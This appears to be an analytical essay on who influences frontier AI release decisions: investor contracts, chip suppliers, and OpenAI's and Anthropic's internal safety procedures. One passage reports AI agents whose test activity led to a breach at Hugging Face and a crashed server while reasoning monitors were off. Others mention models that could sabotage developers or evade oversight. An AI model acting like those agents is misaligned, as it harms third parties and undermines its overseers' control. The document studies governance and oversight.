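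Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI. In principle, the nonprofit could therefore deny its largest investor the most valuable model. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI was a system able to earn early investors about $100 billion in profits.

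| Agreement | Microsoft's licence | OpenAI's choice of cloud | Effect of declaring AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original terms | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Azure only | Microsoft has no rights to the AGI; OpenAI's board decides |
| October 2025 | Runs to 2032 and covers models built after AGI | Microsoft loses its right of first refusal on new computing capacity | Ends Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of revenue, once an expert panel agrees |
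| April 2026 | Runs to 2032, not exclusive | Any cloud, though products normally ship first on Azure | Apparently none |

The last entry rests on the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". It appears in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* and a matching statement from Microsoft (2026), which announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that the companies had called the AGI terms unchanged two months earlier, and he concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed. If they are right, the nonprofit has lost a threat it could have used against Microsoft, although carrying it out would almost certainly have led to a lawsuit. Microsoft also has less reason to argue about whether OpenAI calls its next model AGI.

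Microsoft and OpenAI also disagreed openly over Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI bought large amounts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted that it would dispute the deal but did not go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft. By the end of July, Amazon had invested the full amount for about 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI got its way on choosing suppliers, which is the kind of evidence of power Robert Dahl wanted. Microsoft also gained from the April terms, which ended its revenue-share payments to OpenAI.

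Microsoft now depends on OpenAI as well. It earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its total sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). By then its stake in OpenAI had fallen from about 27% to 24%. OpenAI had also promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI by withholding computing power, but it would damage its own sales and investment.

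None of the rights the companies have described lets Microsoft order or forbid an OpenAI launch. Because OpenAI ships first on Azure, other customers might have to wait if Azure were not ready. The licence may matter more, because it lets Microsoft decide to release OpenAI's models in its own products without persuading OpenAI to move its own launch date. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the two companies' joint safety board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

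### Who could withhold chips from Anthropic

Anthropic has spread its orders among more suppliers. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Its contracts and leases came to $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $213.8 billion of that is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The largest orders with named suppliers show where each supplier might have influence.

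| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Possible replacements | Freedom to withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom and Google, which design the TPU chips together | About $282 billion | Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips, after engineers adapt the software | Limited on existing orders if they must deliver; greater on price and future hardware |
| SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Others that rent out Nvidia chips, probably at a higher price | High from early 2027, when either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
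| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, after similar work | Limited on existing orders if it must deliver; greater on new ones |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Others that rent out Nvidia chips | As for Amazon |

The SpaceX contract stands out because Elon Musk's company owns a direct competitor, xAI, and can easily leave. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. Anthropic normally buys computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so 90 days would be too short to replace $9.3 billion of capacity a quarter in the usual way. When demand exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which it said cost much more than its long contracts. SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in rent by cancelling,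 unless another customer or Musk's own Grok models could use the chips. Musk could threaten to cancel more easily than any other large supplier, but there is no sign that he has.

Anthropic has stricter contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It must pay them whether or not it uses the computing capacity, and it can generally leave only if they seriously break the contract. These terms protect the suppliers' income, but a minimum payment doesn't by itself give them a say in which models Anthropic runs.

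Google and Amazon have other ways to apply pressure. They handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, up from 11% two years earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Reuters, via Business Standard, 2026). They also collect payment from many of those customers and can see Anthropic's prices, while selling AI models of their own. Anthropic warned investors that these arrangements could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power. But each company has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and would lose money if it withheld chips from Anthropic.

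Broadcom has even more reason to keep Anthropic financially healthy. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are lending $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) adds that Broadcom made a similar promise of up to $29 billion in an earlier deal. Broadcom would dislike a long release delay that cut Anthropic's revenue, but if it withheld chips in response, it could end up having to pay the lenders.

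### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion. The commitments averaged $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the revenue, before salaries and most other costs. But the cash and short-term investments would cover commitments at that rate for almost 23 months without any revenue, and the share offering and private sale in November raised more than $107 billion.

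If Anthropic held back a finished model for six months, customers could keep using the older models, so Anthropic would mainly lose the growth that the new one would have brought. If revenue would have grown by 20% a quarter with the new model but stayed flat without it, Anthropic would lose about $11 billion over the two quarters. If revenue would have grown by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the loss would be about $28 billion. Anthropic would survive even the larger loss, which is roughly 12% of the cash it had after the offering.

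The chips would stay in use during the delay. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and training, research and internal use accounted for most of the rest. Demand also exceeded Anthropic's computing power, so for a while the company could probably use the capacity planned for the new model to sell more access to its older ones.

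This would become harder if competitors kept releasing better models. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz thinks was partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's new one impressed them. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A company in this position could lose existing customers as well as growth, which the calculation above leaves out.

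The commitments also rise after the first year. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to Infobae. Subtracting the first year's $69.8 billion leaves an average of about $116 billion a year, while revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic needs a lot of growth, and presumably several new models, to pay those later bills comfortably. The next amendment to the prospectus raised the figures slightly, to $900.9 billion in total and $70.7 billion in the first year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). According to the same article, Dario Amodei explained in 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints.

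On these numbers, Anthropic could have afforded a six-month delay in 2026. The same delay in 2029 might be much harder to afford if revenue grew slowly until then. Executives know this when they sign the contracts, so ordering so many chips may already make a later delay less likely.

### Conditions on the money

Some investors and lenders promise money only if the company meets a condition. They don't have to make demands, because the contract already sets a penalty for failing. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for its leases, through notes that can convert into shares and normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price.

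If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and missed the targets, it would owe about $1.7 billion more in interest a year. Broadcom could also convert the $42 billion of debt into about $49 billion of stock. A delayed model could cause this even if no one at Broadcom knew or cared why Anthropic delayed it. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) relays a more serious warning from the prospectus that some defaults could make much of the lease debt due at once. Holding back a model is not itself a default on a lease, but a long delay could leave Anthropic short of cash and lead to one.

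Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion that depends on milestones, according to the investment company InterCapital. The public descriptions don't specify the milestones. If one were a revenue target or a model launch, Anthropic would have a strong reason not to delay a release, whereas a milestone for installing Trainium chips would put little pressure on release timing.

A funding condition helped push OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, disclosed in 2025 that it might cut its planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, which removed the cap on investors' returns. But investors did not gain control of the board, because the attorneys general had already pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control.

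### Pressure without a right

In November 2023, investors without a vote on OpenAI's board helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive. Investors may be able to influence a model's release in the same way, by threatening not to invest again or by telling executives what they expect. A chief executive who knows that a funding round closes in March may also launch a model in February without investors asking her to.

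Cloud companies can also apply pressure through their sales teams. If Anthropic delayed a model, Amazon's salespeople could recommend a competitor's model to waiting customers without breaking any contract. This pressure could also favour caution, since a cloud company that resells Claude would hear complaints from its customers if the model deleted their files.

Selling shares to the public may weaken suppliers' influence but strengthen the stock market's. Anthropic said the offering could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. It now has to publish results every quarter. Public stockholders cannot replace the board against the founders' wishes, but a falling share price could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or keep staff, many of whom own stock.

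There is no direct public evidence that an investor or supplier changed the release date of a named model. Such evidence might be an email, board paper or testimony showing that the date changed after an investor complained, along with some reason to think it would not have changed anyway. The lack of such evidence should only slightly lower our confidence that investors regularly dictate launches, because most of the contracts are secret. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic included some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, but the public report left out much of the detail.

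### Whether the AI industry has one elite

The same companies appear in many of these deals. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, sells it chips and competes with it through Gemini. AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC also bought Anthropic shares in the $26 billion private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. OpenAI has a warrant to buy up to about a tenth of AMD. These ties don't by themselves show that one connected group runs the industry.

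The sociologist Michael Useem made a careful version of this argument about big business in *The Inner Circle* (1984). From interviews with executives in the United States and Britain, he concluded that people who sat on several large companies' boards formed a distinct group. Seeing many firms from the inside made them think about what was good for business in general, and governments listened to them more than to executives who knew only one company. The group depended on shared board memberships because directors who met regularly could exchange information and learn to trust one another.

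OpenAI and Anthropic have no directors in common, which proves little because American antitrust law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of competing companies. Their directors' past careers overlap more. In the late 2000s, Reed Hastings was a director of Microsoft and Chris Liddell was its finance chief, and both are now on Anthropic's board. Paul Christiano was one of Anthropic's trustees before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. These connections could help people reach each other in a crisis, but they don't show that the companies coordinate their releases.

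In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), the sociologist Mark Mizruchi argued that the group Useem described had since fragmented. After the Second World War, strong unions, an active government and the big banks had pushed business leaders towards compromise. The banks mattered partly because executives from many industries met on their boards. As all three grew weaker from the 1970s, companies became good at winning favours for themselves but bad at acting together. In *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (2016), Johan Chu and Gerald Davis found that the network of shared directors broke up after 2000, as companies stopped favouring recruits who already sat on other boards.

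Chip makers and cloud companies now hold something like the banks' old position, since every AI company needs computing power and some of the suppliers also lend money. But the old banks did not usually compete with their borrowers, while Google and SpaceX compete with the AI companies they supply. The suppliers and investors also disagree with one another. Microsoft objected to Amazon's investment in OpenAI, and Musk, whose company rents chips to Anthropic, has sued OpenAI. Under Dahl's conditions, a group that disagrees this much about important decisions is not yet a ruling elite, even if its members own many shares in one another's companies.

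No well-known network study maps both the shared directors and the investments that connect the frontier AI companies. Such a study would need to treat the two kinds of link separately, because a shared director can hear a board discuss a model, while an investor with non-voting stock may learn of it from the news. It would also need to examine a decision in which suppliers shared an interest, such as an industry-wide pause in training, which could hurt both chip makers and cloud companies. If those suppliers worked together and stopped the pause, Useem's theory would fit the industry better than Mizruchi's.

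## Following a model through the release procedure inside the firm

Even when an investor wants a model released by a certain date, someone inside the company has to approve it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on who gives that approval when a model might be dangerous. The latest known version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025, but the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy every few months, and the latest known version took effect on 8 July 2026. Both policies cover only extreme harm, so neither gives a reason to hold back a model for lesser faults such as giving bad legal advice.

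### From the testers to the chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

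Someone first has to decide whether OpenAI's policy applies. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some changes to existing models, such as publishing the weights. Minor updates count only if they turn out to be much more capable than expected. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, settles unclear cases, but only those that someone notices and brings to it.

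Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to estimate what a determined criminal could get out of it. Each test has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

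If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways harm could happen, the safeguards against each and how well those safeguards work. The group can request more tests, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation goes to the chief executive or his designee, who makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". He appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who ultimately decides what the group recommends. An adviser who keeps objecting could therefore lose the position within a year without being dismissed. But overruling the group could draw scrutiny, because OpenAI promises to document its reasoning, and employees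 may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

The board's Safety and Security Committee comes last. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the chief executive does not have to wait for either. The committee has since gained the right to halt a release. Not For Private Gain pointed out that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the policy to mention this.

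The advisory group also reviews proposed changes to the policy. The chief executive again decides, and the board can reverse the decision. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's September 2024 promise that the committee would approve an integrated framework for model launches. The committee may have approved the 2025 version, but the written procedure does not require its approval for the next one.

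In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more demanding process. A model starts in research on isolated computer systems and must pass a safety review before employees can use it, then another before outside customers can. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording leaves room for somebody to choose which determinations the group sees, which would give that person considerable authority in practice.

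### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, which covers all its public models and some internal ones. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and release plans.

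The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the policy. The job includes approving certain training and release decisions, interpreting unclear passages and receiving reports that colleagues have broken the rules. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, took the job in 2024. If he still holds it, both people who must approve a Risk Report belong to Founder LLC. The policy's governance rules do not cover disagreements between them.

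After the executives approve a report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The feedback is probably the most useful part for a director, because it may include objections that the executives rejected. At least 200 employees also get the full report. Since April 2026, the policy has required regular briefings for the trustees, so they may hear about a model before its launch. But an ordinary launch doesn't require approval from the trustees or the board.

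As an exception, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument executives might make that a dangerous model is acceptable partly because competitors' models already create much of the same danger. Kevin Frazier had not seen any explicit mandate for release decisions to go to the board, and this rule comes close to one. It also gives the trustees a direct say, where they would otherwise have to act through the directors they elect. However, the officer interprets the policy, so one of the two executives seeking approval may also judge whether the competitors' models played a "major" role.

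The trustees can also order an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) dates both powers to a revision in April. The reviewers publish their criticisms but cannot block anything. A review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need.

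The chief executive and the officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board decides after consulting the trust. Anthropic's executives therefore cannot loosen their own rules without the directors, while OpenAI's chief executive can loosen that company's rules unless its board steps in.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three competitors published comparable policies in 2025: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The companies may have changed them since.

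| Firm | Who prepares or reviews the evidence | Who decides | Main rule in the 2025 policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, who argue in a "safety case" that a model with a dangerous capability is safe enough | An internal governance body, such as a safety council | General release waits until that body accepts the safety case |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership team | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk |
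| xAI | Employees whom the firm makes responsible for particular risks | No named approver | Safeguards and test results should meet limits that xAI sets |

In all three firms, the people who carry out the release procedure work for the company. A Google safety council might be strict, but its members report to the executives whose launch they are judging. The missing approver at xAI probably makes little difference, because Elon Musk can overrule anyone there.

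### How often the person in charge really decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled how often a person with the right to decide actually does so. A superior and a subordinate both investigate the options. The superior has probability *E* of learning enough to judge them, and the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the option he prefers, and she accepts because their interests are close enough that his proposal is usually better than doing nothing. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the superior always has formal authority.

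Suppose, using invented numbers, that a part-time safety committee knows enough to judge one model in ten for itself, so *E* is 0.1, while the full-time staff know enough to judge nine in ten, so *e* is 0.9. The committee's choice prevails 10% of the time and the staff's 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In the other 9% of cases, neither group knows enough.

The committee might then hire analysts and raise *E* to 0.4. But Aghion and Tirole also expected subordinates to work less when a superior is more likely to overrule them. Suppose the staff gain 1 whenever their choice prevails and lose ½*e*² through effort. Their expected net gain, (1 − *E*)*e* − ½*e*², is largest when *e* = 1 − *E*, so their own chance of being informed would fall to 0.6.

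| Invented case | *E* | *e* | Committee's choice prevails | Staff's choice prevails | Nobody is informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-time committee | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Committee with analysts, staff work as hard as before | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| Committee with analysts, staff work less | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 36% | 24% |

The second row is probably closer to an AI company than the third, since staff have to test AI models for other reasons and many of them care about the answer. The larger difference from Aghion and Tirole's model arises when nobody is informed. They assumed that no project would then go ahead, but in a company that has already announced a launch date, doing nothing may mean that the launch goes ahead.

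Real authority held by staff need not be harmful. If the committee would have agreed with four-fifths of the staff's choices, it would be unhappy with only about 16% of all decisions in the first row (0.81 × 0.2), though it would have trouble telling which ones.

OpenAI has a chief executive between the staff and the committee. If he is informed half the time, and the other figures stay as in the first row, his choice prevails in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of cases and the staff's in about 40%. Much of the influence the committee loses by being uninformed may therefore go to the chief executive. The committee can resist by refusing to approve anything it does not understand, but it then has to take the blame for delaying safe models.

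### Models that stay inside the company

A model can do damage before it goes through the release procedure. OpenAI's policy covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used solely by employees, but only if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI can also apply the policy to a half-trained model if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. Of the High thresholds, only the one for cybersecurity requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour during large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the attention to internal use but called the policy not much of a commitment, because OpenAI mostly does not state how certain it must be that a safeguard works.

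The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in this earlier stage, while OpenAI was still training and testing the models. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, employees traced suspicious activity by the agents to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The software that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on those tests. The people who let the testing continue may have thought they were handling a computer fault, but their decision had worse consequences than most launches. It is unclear whether the advisory group heard about it in time.

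OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, and it aims to train frontier models without a live internet connection. In September 2026 it also published guidelines for training in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that these guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, and that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

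Anthropic's rules also allow a gap between internal use of a model and public disclosure of its risks. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. It could make that determination some time after staff began using the model. A model that does large-scale research entirely by itself must always appear in the next Risk Report, but that report could be months away.

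### OpenAI's second framework

In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released to outsiders. It covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework has no such rule, though it does forbid release if the remaining risk is too high. It also leaves out most of the advisory group's duties and says only that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help. The campaigners worry that the Preparedness Framework could become little more than a statement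 of good intentions, because OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking the new, weaker framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The legal framework is stricter in some ways, however. It counts incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than thousands of deaths. It also covers models that manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and Mowshowitz found its reasons unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The legal document therefore offers more to readers worried about AI swaying elections, although OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

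The second framework also gives a role to OpenAI's lawyers, who run the process for changing it and determine which updates are necessary. Executives, the advisory group and several department heads can propose changes, and OpenAI presents the important ones to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks. A lawyer who thinks a test falls outside the legal definition could make that test less urgent without taking part in a release decision.

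### Thresholds that move as models approach them

OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. OpenAI slowed some of its work and announced the rewrite of the framework eleven days later. By September it had classified Astra as Critical and restarted its largest training run, but had not published the new framework.

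Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised its safeguards instead of following a standard set in advance. OpenAI did take the problem seriously enough to accept new monitoring, which Constantin reported had a computing overhead of about 20%. It may also have technically followed its policy, since it described safeguards for Astra before going further. But it was a bad time to decide what counted as adequate protection, because a valuable model was on hold until the company decided.

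On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy containing that threshold. In the current version, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Both conditions are much harder to meet than the old threshold. The new policy also has a separate category for models that could sabotage their developer's work, so a model may attract scrutiny before it crosses the research threshold.

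Anthropic also loosened a smaller rule after breaking it. In 2024 it admitted to finishing a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It gave the plausible explanation that rushing makes the tests worse.

Companies have good reason to revise thresholds, because they wrote the first ones before anyone had seen models this capable. A revision is more suspicious if it comes just as a model nears the old threshold, makes the rule easier to satisfy, and is proposed by the executives who want to release the model. Anthropic makes this fairly easy to check, as it logs its changes and publishes a marked-up comparison with most minor revisions, but it lists none for the February rewrite.

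### Anthropic's promise to pause

The February rewrite also removed Anthropic's best-known promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The promise was already less absolute by May 2025, when the policy allowed Anthropic to take interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if the stronger safeguards a model needed were not ready.

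Anthropic says it made the change because the total danger depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now lists the safeguards it plans to provide whatever its competitors do and, separately, a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

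Some of Anthropic's promises still depend on what its competitors are doing. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also made commitments meant to keep it in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them. Both conditions will be hard to establish. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

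The case for the change depends mostly on what competitors would do during a pause. If they would carry on at the same speed, Anthropic is right that stopping alone might achieve little. But some might slow down too, because they would no longer have to keep up with Anthropic, or because a public pause might frighten governments into acting. An unconditional promise also meant that nobody at Anthropic had to judge whether the world would be worse off without the company at the frontier. Few executives would conclude that the world would be better off without their company. And if every company makes its pause depend on the others, each may wait for another to go first, even if all would prefer a joint pause to a race. Anthropic recognises this problem and would prefer third parties to govern all frontier developers.

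In the policy's favour, a promise that the company would probably have broken under pressure was worth little. Anthropic must also now acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. OpenAI has had its own version of the competitor argument since 2025. It may lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than that company, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Its policy does not require a board vote for this, whereas Anthropic's requires approval from both the board and the trust.

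On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei seemed to promise more than the policy does. In a message the Hindustan Times reported, he wrote that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not yield to business or political pressure. He did not make this conditional on what competitors did, but Mowshowitz understood the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

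Amodei's message and the policy can be reconciled. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so Amodei was promising to use a freedom the policy already gives him. But the policy does not require him to use it, and a later chief executive could reasonably treat the message as Amodei's personal view. The promise would matter most if a competitor released a model first and Anthropic still held back its own model because it was not yet confident in it.

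### Who runs OpenAI's procedure after the changes of 2026

While OpenAI was adding to its written rules in 2026, several of its senior executives left. Parekh (2026), summarising a report by The Verge in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, writes that Fidji Simo, chief executive of AGI deployment, went on medical leave in the spring and stepped down in July. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August after eight months, and Brad Lightcap, the long-serving former chief operating officer, announced that he was leaving too.

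Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over much of their work. He took charge of products when Simo went on leave, and later of almost the whole commercial side. By late August he was running the company day to day and answered only to Sam Altman. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced his departure, days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The leader of the safety organisation helps the advisory group supervise the Preparedness Framework, so his departure may have affected the procedure more directly than the others did.

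Altman is still chief executive, so the final decision on a dangerous model is formally his unless he designates somebody else. OpenAI has not said publicly that Brockman is his designee. If Brockman were, the person responsible for product launches and sales would also be accepting the risks on the company's behalf. Even if he isn't, Altman now gets much of his information about the business from Brockman rather than from several people, and Brockman has a strong interest in launching on time. The advisory group can still give Altman a different view, as long as he keeps appointing people who are willing to.

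## When the board and the chief executive clashed: OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November, the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Few disputes inside an AI company show so clearly who holds power, because the two sides wanted opposite things and both acted. The dispute is also unusually well documented, because several participants testified under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

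### Releases the directors heard about late

Helen Toner, who voted as a director to dismiss Altman, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. According to Daily Journal, she said she was used to the board not being informed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, told the court that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch without any communication with it. Zilis's testimony might be discounted because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but it agrees with that of Toner, who has no known tie of that kind.

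Executives may not have thought the launch important enough to bring to the board. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and developers could already pay to use closely related models. Without a rule on which products go to the directors, forgetting to tell them has the same effect as avoiding them. Either way this was a non-decision, because the directors could have asked for a delay but did not know a launch was planned.

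Two other disputes involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that reviewed new models before release. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

In 2023, the argument was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, needed a review at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department thought it did not need one. Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, and Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no".

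Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder, chief scientist and a director, described the same episode to his fellow directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he admitted that he had heard about it only from Murati. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

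Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who also voted for the dismissal, testified that Altman's false statement concerned the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, according to Sarkari Forms. She or the reporter probably conflated two episodes, since OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, about a year after the Indian test.

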